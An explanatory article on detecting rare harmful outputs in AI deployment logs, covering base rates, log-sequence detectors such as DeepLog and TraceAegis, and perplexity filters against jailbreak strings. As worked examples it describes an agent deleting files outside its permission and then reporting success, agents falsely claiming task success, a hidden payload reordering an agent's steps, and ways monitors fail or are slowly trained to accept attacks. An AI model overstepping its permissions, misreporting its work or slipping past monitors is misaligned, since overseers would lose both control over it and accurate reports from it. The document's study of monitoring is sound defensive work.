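# Detecting rare anomalous and harmful outputs in AI deployment logs, and how tail assumptions change what is flagged

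## Deployment logs, anomaly scores and base rates

A deployment log is the stored record of what a running AI system received, produced and did. Companies that operate chat models and software agents keep these logs for debugging and other routine purposes. They also search them for outputs that should never have happened, such as a wrong medical dose or a command that deletes files outside an agent's task. Such outputs are rare, and the logs are far too large for people to read in full, so companies run a detector, a program that scores every record and sends the highest-scoring ones to a reviewer.

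Most of the theory comes from anomaly detection, a field of statistics and computer security much older than language models. A detector's usability depends largely on how it treats the tail, the part of a distribution far from its typical values, where rare harmful records are mixed with harmless ones that happen to look strange.

### What a log holds

A chat model's log is mostly text. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built a public log, *WildChat*, by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for their transcripts. It holds one million conversations with over 2.5 million turns. Each transcript is timestamped and comes with the user's state and country, some technical request data, and a hashed IP address. The hash is a scrambled form of the network address that lets researchers link conversations without revealing the address.

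An agent, a model that calls tools such as a command line or a booking system until it finishes a task, produces a longer log. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity, lists fields for such logs in *Gen AI*. They include the conversation's identifier, the model, the messages in and out, the number of tokens (word pieces), and the name, arguments and result of each tool call. The two records below are invented, but most of their fields come from that list.

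| Field | Chat model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | conv_0417 | conv_9c2e |
| Input | A parent asks how much paracetamol a two-year-old may have | A developer asks for last month's temporary files to be cleared from the build folder |
| Permissions | None needed | To change the build folder only; the command line does not enforce this |
| Written reasoning | Not kept | Notes that a neighbouring folder holds copies of the same old files |
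| Tool calls | None | List the build folder; delete 212 files there; delete 40 files next door |
| Tool results | None | Success, three times |
| Output | A polite, fluent reply with a dose ten times too high | A message that the clean-up is finished |
| Tokens in / out | 31 / 164 | 5,210 / 890 |

Real logs often hold less than this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still in "Development" status, recommends recording token counts but makes the chat history and system instructions opt-in. Caution is reasonable because message text is likely to contain personal data, but a company that keeps only the recommended fields would see nothing wrong with either record above. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, results and timings, but less consistently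 keep an agent's reasoning or permissions. The row showing that the second deletion was out of bounds is therefore one of those more likely to be missing.

### Unusual, forbidden, harmful

A company can search its log for records unlike the others, records that break a stated rule, or records of harmful outputs. People often talk about these three searches as if they were the same.

Computer security has long distinguished anomaly detection from signature detection, neither of which measures harm. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes anomaly detection as treating whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Signature detection compares activity with patterns that someone has already declared undesirable. Anomaly detectors can catch new attacks that signatures miss, but an attacker may slowly train the detector to treat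 his behaviour as normal.

The invented chat record is harmful, but it reads like thousands of other replies about medicines. It also breaks none of the company's rules if they do not mention doses. The agent's second deletion plainly breaks a rule, but nobody lost anything because the files were old copies.

Real deployment logs contain records that are extreme but probably innocent. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, used the later WildChat-4.8M release and excluded 3,099 hashed addresses that were probably shared networks. Each had more than 161 conversations, or more than three countries, states or languages. These addresses were about 0.2% of all addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, roughly a fifth of the total. An anomaly detector that counted conversations per address would rank many of them at the top of its list.

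In *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, a review of anomaly scoring, Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) point out that accuracy at finding anomalies does not guarantee reliable detection of malicious events. Attackers try to blend in with normal activity, and if many attacks provoke the same reaction from the system, they form their own cluster and no longer look isolated. In their account, an event can be anomalous because it is infrequent, far from its nearest neighbours, or different from what a model predicted, and each of these criteria needs its own cut-off. An anomaly score is therefore evidence about harm, but the strength of that evidence has to be measured separately for each kind of harm.

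### From record to flag

Most detectors follow the same pipeline, which begins with choosing whether to treat a single response, a conversation or a whole agent run as one record. This choice affects any rate computed from the log. WildChat, for example, has one million conversations but 2.5 million turns. The choice also affects what a detector can find. A harm that builds up over six messages may not be detectable in any one of them, and one bad tool call can be missed when a run of several hundred is scored as a whole.

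The company must also decide which records to keep. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive, and they point to network engineers, who may log one packet in a thousand. Sampling at that rate works for measuring common events but is close to useless on its own for rare ones. If ten of a million records are harmful and the company keeps a random one in a thousand, the chance that it keeps any of the ten is about 1%. Srikumar and Nguyen also want heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher, which could help catch rare harmful records.

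Next, the detector turns the record into numbers, for example by computing features. The detector in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looks for "false successes", agent runs that end with a claim of success even though the task failed. It weights each word by how often it appears in the run and how rarely it appears elsewhere, then feeds the weights to a trained classifier. Another way is to give the record to a second language model and ask for a verdict. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests such monitors, which receive the task together with either the solution or the agent's whole run.

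A third option is a likelihood model, which is a probability model of normal records. It assigns each record x a probability p(x), or a density if the data are continuous, that measures how expected the record is.

From these numbers comes the anomaly score, which is higher when the record looks more unusual or suspicious. With a likelihood model the usual score is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability:

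surprisal(x) = −log₂ p(x)

A record with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Zohrevand and Glässer call this "bits of rarity". It has a trap in it. Every particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a surprisal of 100 bits, so a score of 100 bits there is no cause for alarm whatsoever. What matters is how often normal records score that high. Their review includes a second score for this, "bits of meta-rarity":

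meta-rarity(x) = −log₂ P( p(X) ≤ p(x) )

Here X is a record drawn at random from the model, so the formula uses the probability that a normal record is at least as improbable as x. For the coin tosses, that probability is 1 and the score is 0 bits. A detector that flags every record with a meta-rarity of 10 bits or more will flag about one normal record in a thousand, if the likelihood model's tail is accurate.

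Every record that scores above a set threshold is then flagged. A heavy tail shrinks slowly, so extreme values are far more common than a normal distribution predicts. Zohrevand and Glässer note that a fixed threshold raises many more flags in long-tailed data than in short-tailed data. One way around this is to fix the share of records flagged instead of the score. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, flagging the top 10% of runs on the agent benchmark tau2-bench caught 72% of the false successes (95% confidence interval 63% to 80%), and half the flags were wrong. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge with the same review budget caught 13%.

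A person or a more expensive model then reviews the flags, which is slow. In an example from Srikumar and Nguyen, a bank uses agents to take on new clients. The reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one, and that takes knowledge of banking as well as practice in sorting alerts.

### One million records

Four fractions describe how well all this works:

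- The base rate is the share of all records that are truly harmful (or anomalous, if anomalies are the target).
- Recall is the share of truly harmful records that the detector flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* reports its complement, the miss rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless records that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged records that are truly harmful.

Recall depends only on the bad records and the false-alarm rate only on the good ones, so researchers can measure both on a test set with any mixture of the two. Precision, the share of records flagged for a reviewer that are actually bad, changes with the mixture.

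Suppose a log contains one million records, ten of them harmful, so the base rate is 0.001%. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would flag 9 of the harmful records and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The reviewer would receive about 1,009 flags, of which 9 are real, so the precision would be about 0.9%.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

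Precision is one half when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires a false-alarm rate of roughly the base rate times the recall. In this log that is 9 in a million, over a hundred times lower than 0.1%.

| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.0009% (9 in a million) | 9 | 9 | 50% |

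Better recall barely improves precision. If the detector caught all ten harmful records at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.0%. Overall accuracy is misleading because a program that never flags anything would classify 99.999% of the records correctly, compared with 99.9% for the detector. ROC curves, which plot recall against the false-alarm rate, do not reflect the base rate.

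Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection. He imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66% at perfect recall and 58% at a more realistic recall of 70%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it drops to about 2%. Because he grouped the records into events of ten, that last rate produces only 100 false alarms a day. A security officer could in principle check them all, but Axelsson thought the officer would stop bothering. He had no experiments from computer security to support this. He relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which he read as suggesting that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false, and this would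 make 50% precision a lenient target.

He compared published detectors with his requirement and found that every anomaly detector had a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high. Some of the other systems came close to meeting it, though he doubted that their test conditions resembled real use. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, and the ten in a million used here is also an assumption. But large changes in either number would not alter the conclusion that the false-alarm rate limits the detector when harm is this rare.

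Recent tests of monitors for language models mostly use data in which the behaviour being detected is much more common than in the million-record log. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go beyond their instructions, reports a language-model judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-alarm rate. It calculates a precision of about 60% "at realistic base rates", using a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in its test set. In the million-record log, the same judge would raise about 56,000 false flags, and roughly one flag in 5,900 would be real. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) discusses the base-rate fallacy but then assumes 8%, a figure for malicious user queries that it adopts as the closest proxy for bad behaviour by the model. The results of *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* imply that about 7% of its runs were false successes. Some failures may be that common,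 but these precision figures do not apply to the rare harms that worry companies most. Flagging the top 10% of the million records would mean reading 100,000 of them to find at most ten harmful ones.

### Where the threshold falls

At a false-alarm rate of 9 in a million, hardly any harmless records score above the threshold, so there is little data for setting it. Suppose the company has checked 100,000 records by hand and found them harmless. On average, 0.9 of them will score above the right threshold, and there is a 41% chance that none will. The company could instead use the scores of the whole unchecked log, since nearly all of it is harmless. The threshold would still depend on about nine harmless records, a number that would vary by three or so between logs by chance alone. Usage can also change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports huge spikes in daily conversations in the later part of WildChat-4.8M,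 and a threshold set in a quiet month may not suit a month with such spikes.

The number of harmless records a threshold flags can depend heavily on the shape of the tail. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution up to the one-in-a-thousand point, 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If the normal curve continues beyond that point, a threshold of 4.29 flags nine harmless records in a million. If the tail probability instead falls with the inverse cube of the score, the same threshold flags about 370. With recall still at 90%, precision drops from one half to about 2%. Reducing the false flags to nine again would require a threshold of nearly 15, which would miss every harmful record scoring below it. A sample of a thousand harmless records contains, on average, only one score above 3.09, too few to distinguish the two curves. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to assume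 a tail shape beyond the last few data points, either explicitly, by fitting a tail model, or implicitly, by treating the highest harmless score so far as the maximum.

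## Sequence models on server logs and agent traces

Companies searched server logs for anomalies long before they had AI agents to monitor. In *DeepLog* (2017), Du, Li and colleagues proposed an influential detector that needs neither a score threshold nor a fitted tail. *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) lists 42 deep-learning techniques for the problem and identifies DeepLog as the first. An agent's tool calls also form a sequence of events, so DeepLog's method is relevant to agent logs, as is the trouble researchers later had in testing it and its successors.

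### DeepLog's top-k rule

Programs write most of their log lines from templates in their code. Du and colleagues give the example of a template for starting a service on a port, which produces lines such as "Started service A on port 80". DeepLog first uses a parser to recover the template behind each line. The parser replaces the line with the template's number and sets aside the variable parts (here A and 80), which turns the log into a sequence of event types.

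The next step is to train a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward from earlier items. *LogGPT* (2023) describes the method as cutting sequences into short windows and training the network to maximize the probability of the event that follows each window. *ClusterLog* (2023), a later detector built on the same idea, uses windows of ten events.

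In use, DeepLog's network ranks every event type by its probability of coming next, and DeepLog flags any event outside the top k. *LogGPT* explains that k allows for the natural variability of logs, where more than one next event may be normal. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) notes that DeepLog also has a separate LSTM for the variable parts of log messages and the time between events.

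Suppose a file server has five event types (open session, log in, request file, send file, close session) and k is 2. The five-event run below and its probabilities are invented.

| Events so far | Most probable next events | What came next | Surprisal | Result at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Log in 97%, close 2%, request 0.7% | Request | 7.2 bits | Flag |
| Open, request | Send 90%, close 7%, request 2% | Send | 0.2 bits | Pass |
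| Open, request, send | Request 50%, close 34%, log in 14% | Log in | 2.8 bits | Flag |
| Open, request, send, log in | Request 88%, close 11%, send 0.5% | Close | 3.2 bits | Pass |

The flag on the request is correct, because someone obtained a file without logging in. The flag on the later login is probably a false alarm, since one file in seven is followed by a fresh login, perhaps because sessions expire. Raising k to 3 would remove the false alarm but also miss the break-in. A surprisal threshold, such as 5 bits, would have flagged the request but not the login. The top-k rule only counts how many events are more probable than the one that happened, so it doesn't flag the final event, even though that event is less probable than the flagged login.

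This is where the tail assumption hides. In any given context, the chance that a normal event raises a false alarm is the total probability of everything ranked below k:

false-alarm rate per event = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ)

Here p₁ is the true probability of the top-ranked event, p₂ that of the next, and so on. Suppose there are 29 event types and k is 9, the value that *KRONE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer log detector, cites as DeepLog's recommendation. If each event is half as likely as the one ranked above it, only 0.2% of normal events fall outside the top nine. If the probabilities are instead proportional to one over the rank, which is a heavy tail, 29% do. Choosing k = 9 therefore implicitly assumes that the tail is short.

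Small error rates per event also add up over a record. *LogGPT* describes DeepLog as flagging a sequence after several misses, whereas Ma, Liu and colleagues flag it after one. If one miss is enough to flag a session, and misses are independent and occur at the 0.2% rate, a session with nine predictions has about a 2% chance of a false alarm, and one with 90 has a 16% chance.

### HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird

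Researchers commonly test these detectors on the same three public datasets. The figures below are those of Ma, Liu and colleagues.

| | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Hadoop file system running benchmark queries | BlueGene/L supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore | Thunderbird supercomputer at Sandia |
| Log lines | 11,175,629 | 4,747,936 | 211,212,192, of which the first 2 million used |
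| One record | All lines about one block of stored data | A window of lines | A window of lines from one machine |
| Records | 591,899 | 231,564 | 99,026 |
| Event types | 48 | 1,000 | 1,205 |
| Anomalous records | 2.8% | 9.5% | 0.48% |

Several of these numbers depend on preprocessing. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) counts 29 event types in HDFS and 2,746 in BGL, so a k of 9 accepts almost a third of the event types in HDFS and about 0.3% of those in BGL. The paper also divides BGL into 47,479 windows of 100 lines, and 10.1% of these windows are anomalous.

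In BGL and Thunderbird, each line has a label, and researchers usually call a window anomalous if it contains at least one bad line. HDFS has labels only for whole sessions. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) points out that scoring such data line by line would count the normal lines in a bad session as anomalies. In the Thunderbird sample, 5.5% of lines are alerts but only 0.48% of records are anomalous, so the alerts must be concentrated in a small number of records.

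Parsing can also remove information needed to detect anomalies. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (Peng, Chathoth and Lee, 2025) shows BGL lines where a normal event and an anomalous one have the same template. A detector that receives only template numbers cannot distinguish these two lines, however well it models the order of the templates.

HDFS is also highly repetitive. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation* counts how often each event type occurs in each session and finds only 589 distinct sets of counts across 575,061 sessions. In HDFS, 99.96% of sessions have the same counts as at least one other session, compared with 88.9% of windows in BGL. Under the standard Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next record has a new pattern is roughly the share of records whose pattern has occurred exactly once, which is 0.04% for HDFS and 11% for BGL.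 A detector that flagged every new set of counts would therefore rarely flag an HDFS session but would flag about one in nine BGL windows.

### Why the early scores were too high

Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, noted that most deep-learning models had a reported F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.9 on HDFS. They re-evaluated five of these models on four public datasets and found that the results depended significantly on how researchers select the training data, how they group lines into records, what share of the records is anomalous and how noisy the data are. They concluded that the problem "has not been solved yet".

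The way training data is selected can make a detector's score misleading. A researcher can shuffle all the records and train on a random part, or train on the earlier records and test on the later ones. HDFS is so repetitive that shuffling gives nearly every test session a near-duplicate in the training set. Shuffling also puts records from the last week of the log into training, so the detector has already seen event types that appeared only that week. *Try with Simpler* (2023) warns that such leakage hides the problem of unseen log events, which a deployed detector can't avoid. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation* distinguishes a subtler case, in which the researcher keeps the test labels hidden but uses the unlabelled test logs to prepare the detector's inputs.

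Ma, Liu and colleagues re-ran DeepLog, training only on normal records and, for HDFS, on about 1% of the data. On HDFS, its F-measure fell to 0.49 because it caught only 33% of the anomalous sessions, though its precision was 94%. Principal component analysis, a much older statistical method, reached 0.79, and a lookup that flagged any sequence missing from the training set reached 0.72 with no learning. The small training set may account for part of DeepLog's fall, so the gap does not measure how inflated the early scores were. On BGL, DeepLog reached 0.88, while the lookup managed only 0.53.

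### Log detectors in 2026

The field kept growing despite these criticisms. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply language models to software logs. Few appeared before 2023, and anomaly detection and parsing make up about two-thirds of the work. The review still lists changing log formats, rare events and scarce labels among the main difficulties.

KRONE, one of the newer methods, uses a language model to read each template once and extract an entity, an action and a status. For "Open session started", these are session, opening and started. KRONE then breaks every log sequence into short pieces at these three levels. At the top level, a normal run might be session, authentication, communication, and a run that goes straight from session to communication has skipped the login. KRONE compares each piece with stored pieces from normal training runs.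 If a piece is new, a language model judges it using five similar normal pieces as examples, and KRONE saves the verdict in case the piece comes up again. On the three public datasets, the number of model calls was 1.1% to 3.3% of the number of test sequences.

The table compares KRONE with DeepLog and the plain lookup, with precision before recall in each cell. The fourth dataset contains 1,800 sequences from ByteDance's cloud service. The false-alarm rates are calculated from KRONE's precision and recall and the stated dataset sizes.

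| Dataset | DeepLog | Plain lookup | KRONE | KRONE's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 94% / 33% | 56% / 100% | 81% / 99% | 0.7% |
| BGL | 80% / 99% | 36% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 1.0% |
| Thunderbird | 50% / 100% | 12% / 100% | 60% / 100% | 0.4% |
| ByteDance | 68% / 100% | 27% / 100% | 87% / 99% | 4% |

Thunderbird has the lowest false-alarm rate, but it also has the lowest precision because only about one record in 200 is anomalous. In the million-record log, where anomalies are far rarer, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would mean 4,000 false flags.

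Most of KRONE's advantage over the lookup comes from cutting sequences into pieces. With the language-model judge switched off, its F-measure on HDFS is 0.87, compared with 0.89 for the full system and 0.72 for the lookup. The judge helps most on Thunderbird, where it raises the score from 0.62 to 0.75. The comparison with rival methods is less reliable. Two of them, LogAnomaly and LogRobust, have identical scores to two decimal places on three of the four datasets. On ByteDance's data both have 100% recall and 21% precision, about the same as flagging everything. Either these methods fail completely with so little training data or the re-runs were poorly tuned.

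Ma, Liu and colleagues also found that 98% of the true anomalies in BGL and 100% of those in Thunderbird are visible in the status of a single action, whereas 94% of those in HDFS are visible in the order of entities. Good results on the two supercomputer logs are therefore weak evidence that a detector can model long sequences. HDFS tests that ability better, but it has very little variety.

### TraceAegis

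In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to AI agents, treating each agent run as one record. They use only what a gateway between the agent and its tools can log: which tools the agent called, in what order, and each call's input and output. They chose this limit because an outside party often has no access to an agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of the agents used to test TraceAegis sends patients to the right clinic. It looks up symptom keywords, asks a triage tool for departments and then fetches a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it may call orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. An exact lookup would treat these as two different patterns. TraceAegis instead gives each tool a level, starting from the tool's earliest position in normal runs and adjusting until the levels are consistent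 across all the runs. Both departments get the same level. TraceAegis then splits the run into two units, keywords–triage–orthopaedics and keywords–triage–psychiatry, so the order of the departments no longer matters.

A language model then turns the units into rules. If one normal run links knee pain to orthopaedics and another links arm pain to orthopaedics, the merged rule accepts either symptom. TraceAegis flags a new run if any of its units uses a sequence of tools that never occurred in the normal runs. If the sequence is familiar, a language model checks the run's conditions against the stored rule, so TraceAegis should still flag a run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat.

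Two features of this design could let attacks through. First, under the instructions for checking conditions, one pair of similar items is enough for a match, even if there are extra items, so a malicious request attached to a genuine symptom might pass. Second, new runs can add relations between tools but cannot cancel existing ones, so if an attack gets into the supposedly normal runs, its pattern stays acceptable. This is a version of Axelsson's worry about attackers who slowly train the detector to accept their attacks.

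Liu and colleagues built a benchmark with the clinic agent and an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, it contains 1,300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs follow unseen, malicious sequences, and the other half follow familiar sequences with something wrong in the content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The paper reports precision, recall and accuracy but not false-alarm rates, so the rates below are calculated from its figures, which imply that each test used 300 harmless runs. Each cell gives recall, then the false-alarm rate.

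| Agent and judging model | Model alone | Model with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% / 5% | 96% / 3% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% / 2% | 97% / 8% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% / 4% | 93% / 7% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% / 2% | 93% / 6% |

TraceAegis improves recall in every row, most of all for runs with a familiar sequence but the wrong content. GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of 150 such purchasing runs alone and 130 with TraceAegis. But false alarms also rise in three of the four rows, by enough to lower precision at any base rate. This drop in precision does not show in the F-measure because half of the test runs are abnormal.

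Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on a production agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. Internal testers planted 140 attacks that disturbed the agent's sequence of steps. In one attack, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis flagged 132 of the 140 attacks, or 94.3%. Liu and colleagues call this figure "accuracy", but it is recall, and they don't report how many harmless runs TraceAegis flagged in the same trial.

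### Other detectors for agent logs

Only nine of the 90 studies in the survey of agent logs by Wang and colleagues are about detecting anomalies, which shows how young this work is. Three of the nine use explicit signals from the run, such as its timing, structure or sequence of actions. One of these, by George and colleagues, uses repeated calls with similar content to identify agents stuck in a loop. The other six ask a language model whether the run fits the task or the safety requirements. TraceAegis combines both approaches by checking the order of the tools and then their content.

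Seven of the nine studies demonstrate their method on more than one agent system. This is better than much of the work on server logs, where a detector often needs a separate model for each system. Only four of the nine methods can raise a flag while the agent is still working, and only three can identify the agent or tool call responsible. Eight depend on a reference outside the log, such as a policy or a description of the task. The survey compares the methods' design and scope but not their error rates, so it doesn't show which type raises fewer false alarms.

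Wang and colleagues also warn that many methods shorten or filter long runs before judging them, and that later stages cannot recover a decisive step lost this way. A problem may also lie in what passes between two agents rather than in the behaviour of either one, so a detector that judges each agent separately can miss it.

### What carries over from servers to agents

Order matters in both server logs and agent traces. A server that sends a file before the login has done something wrong even if every step is normal on its own, and so has an agent that reports before it checks. Agent traces also repeat the same patterns, as server logs do, if the agent does a narrow job. The clinic agent follows a fixed workflow and the vulnerability agent a largely fixed one, so a modest number of normal runs can cover most of the patterns they will produce.

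A general coding agent is much less predictable. If it has to read ten files before making a change, it can read them in 3.6 million acceptable orders. TraceAegis's levels handle reordering, but they don't help when the task is new and calls for a combination of tools that no earlier run contained. The share of one-off patterns, which the Good–Turing estimate relies on, might be 0.04% of a storage system's log but most of a coding agent's. A detector that flags unfamiliar patterns would then mostly flag ordinary work.

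Tool names also carry less information than server events. The coding agent in the previous section listed a folder, deleted files there and then deleted files in a neighbouring folder where it had no permission. A top-k rule would probably pass the second deletion, because one deletion often follows another. The two deletions differ in the folder's name, which a DeepLog-style parser sets aside as a variable part. Peng and colleagues found the same weakness in BGL's templates. It is worse for agents because a single command-line tool can do almost anything, depending on its input.

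Normal behaviour also changes whenever the company replaces the agent's model. *LLM4Log* treats drift from software updates as a central problem for server logs, and a new model is another source of drift. It may plan differently or check its work more often, and both changes would look like anomalies against the old profile. Ma, Liu and colleagues suggest that KRONE could handle change by adding branches for new templates and removing expired ones. The company could update an agent's profile in a similar way, but it would need runs from the new model that it knows to be harmless. If it doesn't check those runs, any harmful behaviour in them becomes part of the new profile.

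## Perplexity filters and the gap between unlikely and harmful

Detectors like DeepLog reduce each log line to an event type before scoring it. A chat reply has no event types, but a language model gives every token in it a probability, so a company can score the text directly. The simplest score is the average surprisal per token. Researchers usually report its exponential, called perplexity:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

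Here t is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. A perplexity filter flags every text that scores above a threshold.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a short message. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4. If a typing error replaces the last token with one of probability 1/4,096 (12 bits), the average rises to 4.5 bits and the perplexity to about 23. In a 100-token message whose other tokens average 2 bits, the same error raises the perplexity only to about 4.3.

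Perplexity depends on the average surprisal per token, so short texts get more extreme scores. If the surprisals of single tokens are independent with a standard deviation of σ, the average over t tokens has a standard deviation of σ/√t. With a mean of 5 bits, a σ of 4 bits and a normally distributed average, a perplexity threshold of 1,000 (about 10 bits per token) flags about one harmless four-token text in 150, but fewer than one 25-token text in a billion. Real surprisals are skewed and depend on their neighbours, so the true rate for 25-token texts is probably much higher, but a single threshold would still flag harmless short texts far more often than long ones.

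### The 2023 tests

Interest in these filters grew in 2023, when Zou and colleagues published a program that generates attack strings. Adding such a string to a forbidden request can make a chat model comply. Most of the strings are gibberish, so a language model assigns them very low probability.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 such prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small, older language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Alon and Kamfonas also scored 79 human-written jailbreaks and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, but many of these were very short, whereas the attacks were long, so they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length.

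Their paper reports F2 scores, a version of the F-measure that weights recall more heavily than precision, but no false-alarm rates. The rates below follow from those scores if the test set held about 26,000 ordinary prompts and the plain thresholds caught none of the handwritten jailbreaks.

| Detector | Recall on machine-generated attacks | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | About 100% | About 1% |
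| Perplexity above 1,000 | About 93% | About 0.2% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 99% | About 0.004% |

The classifier's false-alarm rate would be good enough for many uses, but it is based on a single false alarm. Two-thirds of the ordinary prompts came from one instruction dataset, and only 4% came from people's conversations with a chatbot. The classifier missed four machine-generated attacks (the paper's text reports none, but its table lists four) and all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set.

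In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two filters on five chat models. One scored the whole prompt. The other scored windows of ten tokens and flagged a prompt if any window was too improbable, so that a short burst of gibberish would stand out. At most 1% of the attack strings passed either filter. On ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6% of prompts on average and the windowed filter 9%. The rates depended heavily on the scoring model. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of ordinary prompts with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco.

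Jain and colleagues set each threshold at the highest score in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. This is a crude tail assumption, and it means that every request in AdvBench passes the filter by design. The filter detects strange strings, so it can miss harmful requests written in ordinary English. Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed" and thought it would be more useful as part of a larger system.

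### Perplexity in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers attacks hidden in material a model retrieves, such as emails. Perplexity thresholds worked "extremely well" against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics may cause many false alarms, according to the paper, but for this test it reports only the share of attacks detected.

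Other methods examine a prompt token by token instead of giving it a single score. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token and uses its context to help decide whether it belongs to an attack. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) looks for a point in the prompt where the model's uncertainty about the next token changes. Its test set includes machine-generated strings that read like normal text, which a plain perplexity filter has little chance of catching. Both methods find where a prompt stops looking natural, but neither measures whether anything in it is harmful.

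### Fluent harm and harmless noise

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities for three harmless sentences. "This film is good" scores 137 and "This film is bad" scores 237, although they mean opposite things. "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. The best threshold Alon and Kamfonas found using perplexity alone was about 1,000, which would flag only the sentence with the typo.

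Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity scores among harmless prompts that were short or contained code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages. A company that used such a filter would therefore send its reviewers a disproportionate number of messages from programmers, poor spellers and speakers of languages that are rare in the scoring model's training data. One-word prompts such as "Yes" and "Continue", which are ordinary in a conversation, got no valid score because GPT-2 was given only the isolated word.

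Harmful text can be as fluent as harmless text. The invented reply about paracetamol may differ from a correct one by a single digit. Even if that digit is improbable, it barely changes the average log-probability of a 164-token reply.

### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

Research on images suggests that a better likelihood model would not fix this. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of things like frogs, horses and trucks. They then gave it pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. Although Glow can compute the density of any image exactly, the house numbers did not score as anomalies.

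Glow, which had trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, instead gave the house numbers a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. Bits per dimension is the usual measure for images and gives the average surprisal per colour value, much as text models are scored by the average per token. An image has 3,072 colour values, so the average house number was about 3,300 bits less surprising than the average new photograph. The same reversal occurred between a clothing dataset (2.96 bits) and handwritten digits (1.83). It also appeared in two other types of model, and averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood.

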